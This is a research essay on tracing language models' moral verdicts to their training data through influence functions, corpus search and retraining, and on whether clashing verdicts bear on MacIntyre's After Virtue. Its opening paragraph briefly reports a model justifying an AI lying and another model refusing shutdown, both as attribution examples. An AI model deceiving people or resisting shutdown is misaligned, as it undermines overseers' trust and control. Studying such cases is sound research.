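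One of the paper's examples comes close to a moral verdict. A 32-billion-parameter model, prompted to justify an AI lying, gave an answer based on privacy, which STRIDE traced to journalism about sentient AI and policy writing on data rights. Dagli and colleagues take this as a sign that models assemble moral frameworks from separate bodies of text. However, STRIDE also traced another model's refusal to be shut down to advice for contractors about a government shutdown. Only retraining could show whether the first example is more meaningful than the second.

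### Other savings

Several other methods from 2026 each reduce one part of the cost. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores a simplified version of each compressed gradient. For the fine-tuning data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this cut the index from 1,639 to 81 gigabytes and the time to answer 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds. One extra training step on the documents it ranked highest had only a slightly smaller effect than the same step with LoGRA. The team did not test pretraining data, where storage would still be a problem. One setting for a 70-billion-parameter model used about 94 kilobytes per example, which would come to 1.3 petabytes for 13.7 billion passages.

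LoRIF still requires computing every gradient once, a step that better software can speed up. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.2 times the throughput of the fastest competing library, and attribution runs on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. Those runs show that the models fit in memory, but each scored only 512 sequences, so they don't show that scoring a whole corpus is affordable.

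A small encoder trained to imitate gradient-based scores can find influential examples with less computation. In tests reported in *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026), such an encoder was 18 to 35 times faster than LoGRA, depending on the size of the model LoGRA used. It was nearly as accurate as another gradient method at finding toxic examples, but its accuracy fell significantly on kinds of text it had not seen in training. For moral verdicts, its training set would therefore need examples from every strand. Even then, it might learn to recognise register, so it would have to pass the test with planted rules before it was used.

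*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) describes what may be the best method for a study of strands, because it scores whole subsets of documents. It subtracts a penalty when documents push the model in similar directions, so near-duplicates don't all count in full. Its average linear datamodeling score was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for the best alternative, and preparing it took 0.27 days instead of 2.2. The test used a model with only 50 million parameters and measured how well it predicted benchmark text, so the method still needs a trial on verdict margins in a larger model.

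### Open and closed models

Attribution requires both the model's parameters and the text it was trained on, but many developers release only the parameters. The table compares some of the model families that attribution researchers have used.

| Model family | Parameters | Pretraining text | Post-training data | Checkpoints from during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Public | Public for every stage | Public |
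| Apertus (2025) | 8 and 70 billion | Reproducible from public sources and scripts | Public | Public |
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile | None, as the models are only pretrained | Public |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 0.5 to 72 billion | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Olmo 3 is the best fit for a full study because researchers can search the data from each training stage and check whether a pair of opposite verdicts already exists after pretraining or appears only in the finished assistant. Pythia is useful for cheaper work on how influence changes during training, although its older models may not give stable verdicts. Outsiders can compute gradients for Qwen2.5 but have no pretraining documents to score. The 32-billion-parameter model in the STRIDE example was a Qwen2.5 model that Dagli and colleagues had trained further on a public corpus. They could search only that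 corpus, not the text from which the model had first learned to discuss lying.

With a closed model, an outsider can find contradictory verdicts by sampling answers, and can sometimes read the probabilities of a few tokens. They cannot compute gradients, search the training text, inspect earlier checkpoints, or retrain the model without a particular strand of that text. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can trace the model's verdicts to its training data.

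### What is feasible now

Matlin and colleagues argue that the cost of attribution should include everything needed to reach a usable finding. For moral verdicts, checking the scores could take much more compute than producing them. The test with planted rules needs ten models, plus another 15 to compare three ways of removing documents, even if each run removes the documents for all the rules at once. At 1.4 billion parameters, these 25 runs would take about 5,800 GPU-hours.

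| Work | Estimated cost | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Score a 0.1% sample for a 7-billion-parameter open model, with extra text from rare strands | 250 GPU-hours, plus up to 1,600 for labelling | Academic group |
| Train 512 models with 30 million parameters on different mixtures | 100 GPU-hours | Academic group |
| Pretrain four models with 1.4 billion parameters, with and without two strands, three times each | 2,800 GPU-hours | Academic group with a generous computing grant |
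| Test the scores with planted rules at the same size | 5,800 GPU-hours | Academic group with a generous computing grant |
| Score all 6 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model | 230,000 GPU-hours | Large laboratory |
| Pretrain four 7-billion-parameter models on about 6 trillion tokens each | 930,000 GPU-hours | Large laboratory |
| Trace a closed model's verdicts through its own training data | Depends on the model | Its developer |
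| Measure every document's effect by retraining without it | 13.7 billion pretraining runs | Nobody |
| Attribute a moral verdict to individual pretraining documents with known accuracy | No method has passed a suitable test | Nobody yet |

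## What studies of open models show about the sources of moral judgments

Until an attribution method passes a suitable test, researchers have to use simpler tools to study where moral verdicts come from. The closest study is *One Model, Many Morals*, which Sualeha Farid and colleagues at the University of Michigan released in September 2025 and have since revised. They asked 13 open models moral questions in six languages. They also searched the entire training corpus of one of the models, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases from its answers.

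### How OLMoTrace works

The search used OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which also develops the OLMo models. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues explain in *OLMoTrace* (2025), the tool looks for stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. The corpus contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too much to scan for every answer. The developers therefore built an index that lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that begins there. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. The program goes to the place where the phrase would be, and one of the two neighbouring entries gives the longest match. For each answer, the tool does the following:

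1. It finds every stretch that appears in the corpus, ignoring any that lies inside a longer match. A stretch must consist of whole words and cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the least probable stretches, which tend to be long and to contain unusual words. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer and discards the rest.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages that contain each remaining stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
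4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the question and answer together as the query.

OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to search the training data for sources of an average answer, and it identifies them only by shared wording. Liu and colleagues assume that matching text is likely to be influential, but they warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer or as support for it.

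### What the search found

Farid and colleagues traced 26,382 English answers from eight sets of moral questions. More than 90% of the matched documents came from DCLM, the general web crawl that supplies most of OLMo-2's pretraining text, and 96.4% came from pretraining as a whole. Drawing documents at random from the corpus would give nearly the same pretraining share, so the 96.4% is little evidence that moral judgments come from pretraining. The table includes mid-training, a short stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more selective text.

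| Training stage | Share of documents in the corpus | Share of matched documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Mid-training | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.05% | 2.8% |

Post-training documents turn up about 50 times as often as expected from their number, but this may only reflect style. Farid and colleagues point out that the later training stages contain step-by-step explanations much like the ones the model wrote.

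They listed the web pages that matched most often but did not sort the documents by moral strand. A textbook chapter on ethical decisions in management had the most matches, with 10,923, followed by a debating site's page about utilitarianism, with 10,278. Two pages of a Christian pastor's blog had 8,159 matches each, and two copies of an essay on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann had 7,280 each. One of the blog pages is a monthly archive that probably contains the other, so the search seems to have counted the same words twice. Anyone using such counts to compare strands would first have to remove the duplicates.

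Some matches also provide little evidence about moral learning. Farid and colleagues sorted the matched passages and found wording repeated from the question, formatting phrases and technical terms from ethics. The technical terms were most common where the test questions referred to ethical theories. A page about utilitarianism could match thousands of answers because the subject appeared in the questions.

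### Does low overlap show abstraction?

Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the English answers matched the retrieved text word for word, and the overlap was nearly equal for correct and incorrect answers. About 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's step-by-step reasoning, 12% in its explanation and 1% in the decision. Farid and colleagues conclude that the results fit better with the model abstracting from varied training text than with it directly reproducing memorised judgments.

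The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, partly because the tool discards most of the shorter and more common matches before anyone measures the overlap. It is also not entirely clear what the 3.1% measures. The paper describes it as a share of tokens, but also as "span density", its name for the quantity that the tool caps at 0.05. The capped quantity is the number of matching stretches of text per token. If the 3.1% also counts stretches, the share of matched words must be several times higher, since each stretch usually contains several words.

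The small share of matches in the decision is also unsurprising, because a decision is only a word or a digit long and the filter favours long, unusual stretches of text. The equal overlap for correct and incorrect answers is more informative, because it suggests that the model did not score well by repeating remembered text. But it has little bearing on the inheritance conjecture, under which both of a model's opposed verdicts can come from training text, whichever one the test counts as correct.

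Exact matching can also lose a source when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the originals of code snippets after the names in them were changed. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below that of another method, because every new name split the match into fragments that many files share. Similarly, an answer about the family house has to mention the particular mother, promise and sale, so it will rarely repeat a long passage even if the model learned the verdict from a few hundred sermons.

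The low overlap makes it unlikely that OLMo-2 copied long passages into its answers. It is equally consistent with the model abstracting its verdicts from a very wide range of text and with it learning them from one kind of text and expressing them in new words. A useful control would be to search the same corpus for phrases from another model's answers, or from answers written by people. If those phrases matched just as often, the overlap could be explained by ordinary English and would not be evidence of what OLMo-2 had learned.

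Farid and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the matches do not establish that particular documents caused a moral judgment. Their data could still support an easy first step in a study of strands, since the matched documents are available and researchers could label them and compare them with a random sample of the corpus.

### Diverging verdicts, converging reasons

The same study found that a model's verdict often depended on the language of the question. On dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged, the models' average F1 score was 0.75 in English and 0.63 in Spanish, but only 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On questions translated from English, even the English and Spanish verdicts differed in 18% of cases.

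The explanations were more alike. Another model scored them against ten ethical theories, and utilitarianism came first in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics did. Divine command theory, which bases morality on a god's commands or religious teaching, never received more than 3% of the weight.

If this result is right, a model could use the same moral theory to reach opposite verdicts. It could defend either verdict on the house by its consequences, citing the family's hurt in one answer and the owner's need for money in the other. That would fit poorly with a simple version of the inheritance conjecture, in which scripture supplies one kind of argument and law another.

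The claim that similar reasoning emerges from different training text calls for caution because it combines results from two models. The analysis of reasoning covers only Qwen3.5-27B, one of the 13 models that gave the diverging verdicts, and the matched documents come from OLMo-2's training data. Qwen's explanations may also reflect a way of presenting answers that it learned in post-training, and different traditions may still determine which consequences it treats as important.

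Some contradictions look more like failures of comprehension. In one example, someone stops exercising with a trainer who is taking a break because of overwork. A model accepted this excuse as reasonable in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it rejected the excuse on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively. If anything, that is a reason to stop, so it would be a mistake to trace the contradictory verdicts to Arabic and English moral traditions.

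### Moral categories after pretraining

Other researchers have looked inside models for the distinctions that moral judgment requires. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models, which had only been pretrained. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They compared a model's average activations on short scenarios and found a direction in its activations for each concern.

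They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Posts about a concern tended to lie further along that concern's direction. This separation was already there after pretraining, though post-training changed parts of the arrangement. Adding a direction to a model's activity shifted its moral answers in predictable ways, so the directions can affect what the model writes.

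In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined three base models from the OLMo family. He trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish sentences about each of six moral concerns from matched neutral sentences, then compared the directions the probes learned. The average cosine similarity between these directions was about 0.26, where 1 would mean a single direction for everything moral and 0 would mean unrelated directions. For a matched set of non-moral concepts, it was 0.013. The models therefore represent the concerns separately but also represent something they share. This pattern appeared early in pretraining.

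The study also covered dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for a dilemma resembled the directions for its two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The conflict was therefore still distinguishable after pretraining in these models, which is some evidence against the worry that training averages value conflicts into one blended verdict.

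Neither study identifies which training text the models learned these categories from. Sermons, court opinions and forum posts all show a concern with loyalty, so a direction for loyalty could come from any of them. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement of the directions to the statistics of the corpus. This is plausible, but testing it would require training models on different text and seeing whether the arrangement changed.

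### Shared components and separate sources

Liga and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce a verdict, concentrating on attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Their November 2026 study covered 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used pairs of phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. As the model processed the worse phrase, they replaced a single head's output with that head's output from the better phrase and measured how much the answer changed.

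Researchers selected ten heads in each model that seemed especially important for moral judgment, then tested them on new pairs about either morality or prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. The heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral and non-moral pairs, with a ratio between the two shares of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The models apparently use much the same components for both kinds of judgment. On 400 scenarios from a standard moral benchmark, removing the heads' output reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

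The models still distinguish the two. When a prompt asked which category an act fell under, they gave the highest probability to the human annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time. Removing the direction that carries this information weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

Shared components don't rule out separate sources, because the inheritance conjecture is about which text shaped the considerations that go into a model's verdicts, not where the model computes those verdicts. Suppose that the shared heads simply add two considerations together in the house example.

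| Wording | Duty to parents | Right of ownership | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.60 | −0.21 | +1.39 |
| B | +0.30 | −1.40 | −1.10 |

Suppose also that the model learned duty to parents mainly from sermons and the second consideration mainly from law. If a model trained without the sermons gave duty to parents a quarter of its original weight, the margin under A would fall to +0.19, while the margin under B would move only to −1.33. The two verdicts would depend on different text, even though the same heads would do the same addition for both. Separate components also don't imply separate sources, because a single collection of sermons could train two components. Liga and colleagues compared morality with other kinds of norm, so it is still unknown whether devotional and legal wordings of one case use the same heads.

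This finding creates a problem for attribution that subtracting margins does not solve. Suppose training on an etiquette column improves the shared heads and makes every verdict 1% stronger. The margin under A rises from +1.39 to about +1.40, the margin under B falls from −1.10 to about −1.11, and the gap widens by 0.025. The column would look like a source of the contradiction although it taught the model nothing about promises or property. The crossed gap would have the same problem. Researchers could detect such documents by also scoring them on non-moral verdicts, such as whether an act is rude or polite. A document that strengthens those verdicts just as much has probably taught the model to judge more decisively in general.

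### What post-training adds

Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, had little effect on which heads mattered. Liga and colleagues found that the heads' shares of the effect in each base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with their shares in its instruction-tuned version. But the total size of the effect sometimes changed considerably, falling by 48% in the smallest Llama model. So the components that produce verdicts seem to come mostly from pretraining, while post-training can alter how strongly a model favours one answer.

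The stances a model expresses can change quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on instruction data and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. One dataset, WildChat, contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and the other, Alpaca, contains instructions and answers written by a language model. On the topics tested, about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

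The models' answers came to resemble their training data. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca hardly made it more neutral, but raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points. Both datasets are meant to teach general helpfulness, not a view of immigration.

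The next stage, preference training, usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the better and worse answers in each pair mostly differed in style and took similar positions. When they trained models on pairs they had written with opposed positions, one algorithm raised support on immigration by 53 points, while another left it nearly unchanged.

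These experiments compare stages of post-training and do not measure how much of a model's moral judgment comes from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, favoured different values depending on whether they were built on Llama or Gemma. The difference came from the base models, although enough preference data could narrow it. An assistant can therefore acquire a moral leaning from its reward model, which may have been pretrained on different text.

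Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started from a Llama model that had been further trained on documents about compassion. They post-trained one version on general helpfulness and another on computer code, then tested both on their judgments about animals. The code version scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness version on the English questions. Training on ordinary helpful conversations had removed much of the effect of the compassion documents. A researcher trying to explain why a verdict has disappeared may therefore need to look at post-training examples that have no moral content.

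Post-training can also hide conflicting views that a model learned in pretraining. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models on everyday decisions in which two cultural values conflict, such as individualism and collectivism, always rewarding the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became unable to answer from the opposite perspective when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched it.

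The loss was largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues trained the Llama model a little further to recognise both perspectives, without training it to adopt either. Its ability to follow instructions from both sides rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained default. The recognition questions closely resembled the test, so some of the gain may be transfer between similar tasks. Still, a model that consistently condemns the sale of the house may have learned the case for permitting it but seldom express it.

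### Which verdicts to trace to post-training first

A researcher can measure both margins in a model such as Olmo 3 after pretraining and again in the finished assistant, then use the results to choose which training data to search.

| Verdicts after pretraining | Verdicts of the finished assistant | Data to trace first |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Opposed | Pretraining |
| The same | Opposed | Post-training, starting with supervised fine-tuning |
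| Opposed | The same | Post-training, to find what suppressed one verdict |

The comparison needs a prompt that suits both models, because a base model may continue the question instead of answering it. If the verdicts are opposed at both stages but the gap between them has doubled, both sets of training data are worth searching.

When no earlier checkpoint is available, the kind of verdict can suggest which training data to examine first. Supervised fine-tuning data is the first place to look when the model is neutral or refuses to judge in one of its answers, approves of whatever the user proposes, or is asked about a public controversy like those in *Value Drifts*. A firm verdict on an ordinary broken promise is more likely to depend on pretraining, but this is an untested guess based on the studies of moral categories.

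Compute is another reason to start with post-training. The post-training data for OLMo-2-32B contains only 1.6 billion tokens. Computing every gradient once for a 7-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 60 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of the time needed for a full pretraining corpus. A search that finds nothing would still be informative, since Rosser and Lee found that several habits that looked like products of fine-tuning persisted after the examples that seemed to produce them were removed.

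### When answers do not mention religion

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage, forgiveness and honesty. None of the questions was about religion. An answer counted as religious if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, even in passing. On average, only 8.4% of answers met this criterion.

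This figure somewhat overstates how rarely the models mention religion. The researchers surveyed 1,125 Americans about 343 questions and kept the 150 on which the models fell furthest short of people's expectations. The language model that judged the answers also seems to have missed some religious references. One printed answer recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, yet it is given as an example of an answer with no religious content. But neither problem is likely to account for most of the gap.

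Scripture may contribute more to the models' moral judgments than it appears to. Wingate and colleagues note that an answer may agree with religious values without naming a religion. A model could learn from sermons that vows to the dying are binding and then write, "You gave her your word, so selling was wrong." Post-training makes this more likely, because it can teach a model to leave out religious language while barely changing its verdicts. Grosse and colleagues found that influence depends less on shared wording in larger models, which also suggests that a strand of the training data can affect an answer that doesn't use its vocabulary.

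Mentioning religion is no better as evidence of influence, because the model may only be matching the register of the question.

Retraining could separate the two effects. A researcher would train one model on the full corpus and another without scripture and commentary, then ask both about the house without mentioning religion. If the second model's answers lost their religious references but its verdict margin stayed the same, those texts supplied only vocabulary. If the margin fell even though neither model's answers mentioned religion, the texts influenced the verdict itself.

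## What a clean, mixed or failed mapping would mean

If researchers ran the whole procedure on the house case and a few dozen similar ones, a clean mapping would mean that opposite verdicts depend on different strands of the training data. A failed mapping would mean that no strand explains the opposite verdicts better than chance. A mixed result, in which only some cases map cleanly, seems most likely. How to interpret any of these results depends on what else could have produced it.

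### Five explanations of opposed verdicts

There are at least five ways a model could come to condemn the sale under one wording and permit it under another.

- Separate strands: it learned "wrong" mainly from one strand, such as religious commentary, and "permissible" mainly from another, such as law. This is the inheritance conjecture.
- Disagreement within one strand: sermons alone, or forum posts alone, supplied both verdicts.
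- General sensitivity to wording: the model's answers change with style and phrasing on any subject, including subjects that have nothing to do with morality.
- Post-training laid over pretraining: the model learned one verdict in pretraining, and post-training added a habit, such as siding with the user, that only one of the wordings triggers.
- Shared concepts weighted by context: the model learned from text of every kind that promises and ownership both matter, and the wording determines which counts for more.

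The table gives what each predicts. The last column refers to the four crossed wordings of the house case.

| Explanation | Document scores | Retraining without a strand | Register-controlled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate strands | Different strands support the two verdicts | Removing one strand weakens mainly one verdict | Opposition remains, and the same strand supports "wrong" in both registers |
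| Disagreement within one strand | One strand has large scores in both directions | Removing that strand weakens both verdicts | Opposition remains, and one strand supports both sides |
| Sensitivity to wording | High scores go to text that resembles the prompt, whatever the verdict | Removing a strand also changes non-moral answers in its style | Verdicts follow the register, or the opposition disappears |
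| Post-training over pretraining | Post-training examples account for the switch | Removing pretraining strands changes one verdict at most | Opposition appears only in the finished assistant |
| Shared concepts | The same documents, from many strands, affect both wordings and related cases | Removing any one strand changes little | Verdicts follow the consideration, and no strand stands out |

No single column of the table separates all five cases. In three of them, the verdicts still conflict after controlling for register, and only retraining can then show whether the conflict comes from one strand of the training data, two strands, or no particular strand. If strands overlap, researchers would have to remove them together to distinguish this case from shared concepts, which should survive as long as novels and news remain in the data.

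The post-training row needs particular care because a post-training example that shapes the form of an answer can look like the source of its verdict. In *One Model, Many Morals*, answers in languages other than English matched relatively more text from the later training stages, but this too may only reflect style.

More than one explanation could also be true of the same case. A model might both have learned the arguments for "wrong" mostly from sermons and respond too strongly to the word "covenant".

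### How much a clean mapping should change anyone's mind

A clean mapping supports the strand explanation only to the extent that the other explanations make it unlikely. Strands and style are the easiest explanations to confuse. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a study without register control would produce a clean mapping with probability 0.6 if strands were the source of the opposed verdicts and 0.2 if style were. The ratio is 3, so a clean mapping should triple the odds in favour of strands. Retraining would not catch every false result, because removing sermons from the training data also removes most of its devotional prose.

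If the study instead uses crossed wordings, the probability of a clean mapping under the strand explanation falls slightly, to 0.5, because the design is harder to carry out and averages over more noise. Under the style explanation, the probability falls to 0.05, so the ratio of the two rises to 10.

| | Without register control | With register control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a clean mapping if strands are the source | 0.6 | 0.5 |
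| Probability of a clean mapping if style is the source | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Ratio | 3 | 10 |
| Belief in strands after a clean mapping, starting from 50% | 75% | 91% |
| Belief in strands after any other result, starting from 50% | 33% | 34% |

After a clean mapping, someone who began with 20% confidence in the strand explanation would reach 43% without register control and 71% with it. If the mapping is not clean, the odds roughly halve in either design, because the ratio in the bottom row is 0.4 to 0.8 without register control and 0.5 to 0.95 with it. Register control therefore makes success much more informative but hardly changes how informative failure is. To learn more from failure, researchers would need a more sensitive test, with a higher than 0.5 chance of producing a clean mapping when the strand explanation is true.

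Real studies would need to estimate these probabilities from data. Researchers could do this by planting contradictions in two strands of a training corpus, planting others that depend only on style, and counting how often the procedure reports a clean mapping for each kind. The smaller probability is harder to estimate precisely. If one of 20 style-only contradictions produced a clean mapping, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%, and at the top of that range the ratio would fall from 10 to 2. Results from other settings are a poor substitute because they vary. For example, evaluative wording had the larger effect in *Assert, don't describe*, but the paper also cites work on Wikipedia edits about animal welfare in which concrete language about corporate commitments had more total influence than evaluative scorecards.

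The same numbers help with a mixed result. Suppose 12 of 40 register-controlled pairs map cleanly. If style explained all the reversals, about two would do so, and if strands explained them all, about 20 would. A blend in which strands explain a fraction *f* of the pairs should satisfy

0.5*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*) = 12/40

which gives *f* = 0.56, or about 22 of the 40 pairs. This estimate assumes that no third explanation is at work and that the two probabilities are right, so it is only a rough guide.

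It would be more useful to know which pairs mapped cleanly. If the clean ones were mostly about vows and Sabbath observance, and the failures mostly about money and office life, the inheritance conjecture might hold for subjects on which one strand contains a lot of teaching and fail elsewhere. But 40 cases can be grouped in so many ways that some grouping will always look meaningful, so the researchers should write down the groups before they see any scores.

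### Running the procedure on non-moral reversals

Models also reverse themselves on questions that have nothing to do with right and wrong, and a study should put some of these reversals through the same procedure. For instance, both wordings of the house case could state the floor area and end by asking whether the house was "large" or "small". Neither scripture nor contract law has a doctrine about floor area, so if the devotional wording produced "small", the legal wording produced "large", and the scores traced these answers to sermons and court opinions, the procedure would be detecting how the model handles two kinds of prose.

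The rate of clean mappings among moral pairs should be compared with the rate among non-moral pairs. Suppose 24 of 40 moral pairs map cleanly. If 22 of 40 non-moral pairs do too, the moral result has almost no evidential value, however convincing the individual sermons look. If only 4 do, something about the moral cases is different. The two sets should have gaps of similar size, since wide gaps are easier to trace, and the non-moral questions should avoid topics on which the strands have views. For example, whether the price of the house was "fair" would be a bad question, because religious writers have written a good deal about fair prices.

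A different kind of non-moral case can test whether the procedure can find separate sources at all. Botanists call a tomato a fruit and cooks call it a vegetable, so a model may well answer "fruit" in a botanical context and "vegetable" in a culinary one. We should expect these answers to come from two different bodies of text. If the procedure can't trace them to botany and cookery, its failure to trace "wrong" and "permissible" to scripture and law is very weak evidence that those verdicts lack separate sources.

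### A true null or a weak test

When a mapping fails, either the strands don't explain the opposition or the test was too weak to show that they do. A non-significant result is consistent with both, so telling them apart requires knowing how large an effect the data can exclude.

In the house example the crossed gap is 2.22. Suppose it varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and researchers train three models with religious text and three without. If removing the text narrows the gap by 0.1, the 95% interval around that estimate is about ±0.68, so the true effect could be as large as 0.78, or about a third of the gap. This test is too weak to count as evidence against the conjecture. With 20 models of each kind and the same estimate, the interval shrinks to ±0.19. The largest plausible effect is then 0.29, or 13% of the gap, and the researchers could fairly say that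 religious text was not a major source of it. At 1.4 billion parameters, those 40 runs would take roughly 9,300 GPU-hours, although fewer runs would be enough if they were in matched pairs.

Researchers should decide in advance what size of effect would matter, say a fifth of the gap, and claim a true null only if the interval excludes an effect that large. They should also show that the same procedure detects a planted contradiction of that size.

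Researchers may also be tempted to respond to a failed mapping by trying another attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose a method because it supports a desired claim about influence, even after other methods had given negative results. If each of the 12 methods they compared had an independent 0.05 chance of producing a clean mapping from style alone, the chance that at least one would do so is 46%. The ratio of 10 would then fall to about 2, even if the strand explanation made success certain. Methods from the same family tend to agree, so the true chance would be lower than 46%. Researchers should still name their method beforehand and report every method they tried.

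### Propaganda or invention

Some advocates of influence functions argue that when a model gives a false or revisionist account of events in a poorly documented region, influence scores can show whether it absorbed state propaganda, absorbed euphemistic news coverage or made something up for lack of data. If so, scores could also show whether a moral verdict came from a tradition or had no particular source.

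Scores alone can't do this, because even an invented answer comes with a ranked list of documents. If state media supplied most of the text about a region, their articles may top the list just because they contain its place names, whether or not the model learned the false claim from them. Sindlinger and colleagues describe the general problem that a document can score highly for a feature that merely occurs alongside the one of interest. The opposite error is also possible. A model might learn a slant from thousands of articles that each have a tiny score, and the answer would then look invented. Scores also can't show that an article is propaganda, since that depends on who wrote it, why, and whether it is accurate.

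Still, false claims that a model absorbed should behave differently in tests from those it invented. An absorbed claim should recur when researchers sample the answer many times, while invented details are more likely to vary. If researchers retrain the model without the suspect articles, an absorbed claim should weaken or vanish, whereas the model would probably replace an invented claim with another invention. Researchers could also ask about fictitious events in the same region to see what influence scores look like when there is nothing to absorb. The advocates' claim is therefore plausible for a procedure that includes these checks and uses influence scores to choose which articles to remove.

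### Would a clean mapping support MacIntyre?

If every control succeeds, and the model's "wrong" depends on sermons and its "permissible" on court opinions, the mapping would show plurality, the existence of two bodies of moral writing that disagree. That would not confirm *After Virtue*, because MacIntyre's claim is about fragmentation, which requires premises to have lost the context that once made sense of them.

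A sermon on vows usually has that context. The preacher believes in a God who hears vows, addresses a congregation that shares the belief, and has some account of what a human life is for. Contract law has its own context of courts, precedents and reasons for enforcing some promises but not others. Meléndez, in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement*, discusses MacIntyre's comparison with the taboo rules of Polynesia, which look like arbitrary prohibitions once people have forgotten the beliefs behind them. A verdict traced to a working religious tradition still has those beliefs behind it. MacIntyre complains that the word "pluralism" is too imprecise, because it covers both a jumble of fragments and "an ordered dialogue of intersecting viewpoints". A clean mapping would be compatible with an ordered dialogue.

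A clean mapping could support one version of his idea. The model might learn from sermons that breaking a vow is wrong, then apply the rule in an answer that doesn't mention God, congregation or the purpose of a life. The premise would have lost its context during training rather than in the early modern period, so the result would be interesting for understanding language models but wouldn't be evidence about the history of Europe.

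MacIntyre would expect to find fragments in ordinary modern writing. He says the rival arguments he cites about war, abortion and schooling matter because they are typical, heard in newspaper editorials, high-school debates, radio talk shows and bars. Forum and comment text is the closest equivalent in a training corpus. One person writes "you gave her your word", another writes "it's his house", and neither explains why one consideration should outweigh the other. If both of the model's verdicts came from threads like this, the mapping would be diffuse or would point to a single strand. That would be a failed mapping under the inheritance conjecture, but it might fit MacIntyre's account better than a clean one.

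His later work fits more closely. In *What More Needs to Be Said?* (2008), he describes modern people moving between two kinds of role. As consumers, voters or competitors for jobs, they act on their own preferences and choices. In families, neighbourhoods and workplaces, they have to ask how to achieve goods they share with others. He thinks modern life keeps these roles separate, so people seldom notice that they are at odds with themselves. The man in the example can sell the house because he owns it, but he has to answer for the sale as a son. A model that had learned from people like him could give the owner's verdict in one context and the son's in another, even if it had learned neither from Locke or Exodus.

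### What would count against him

If a clean mapping shows separate traditions and a diffuse one shows fragments, neither result seems to count against MacIntyre's thesis. MacIntyre adds to this worry in the opening chapter of *After Virtue* by arguing that his hypothesis, if true, must seem implausible. To test the thesis, a study would have to examine what the influential passages contain as well as which strand they belong to.

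Annotators could read influential modern passages and record whether each supports its moral premise, for example by explaining what promises are for or why this one yields to the owner's needs. They could also record whether later replies take up both considerations and move towards agreement. MacIntyre should expect most passages to assert their premises without support and most disputes to stay unresolved. If the passages routinely gave such reasons, and people who began from different premises often ended up agreeing, that would count against his view.

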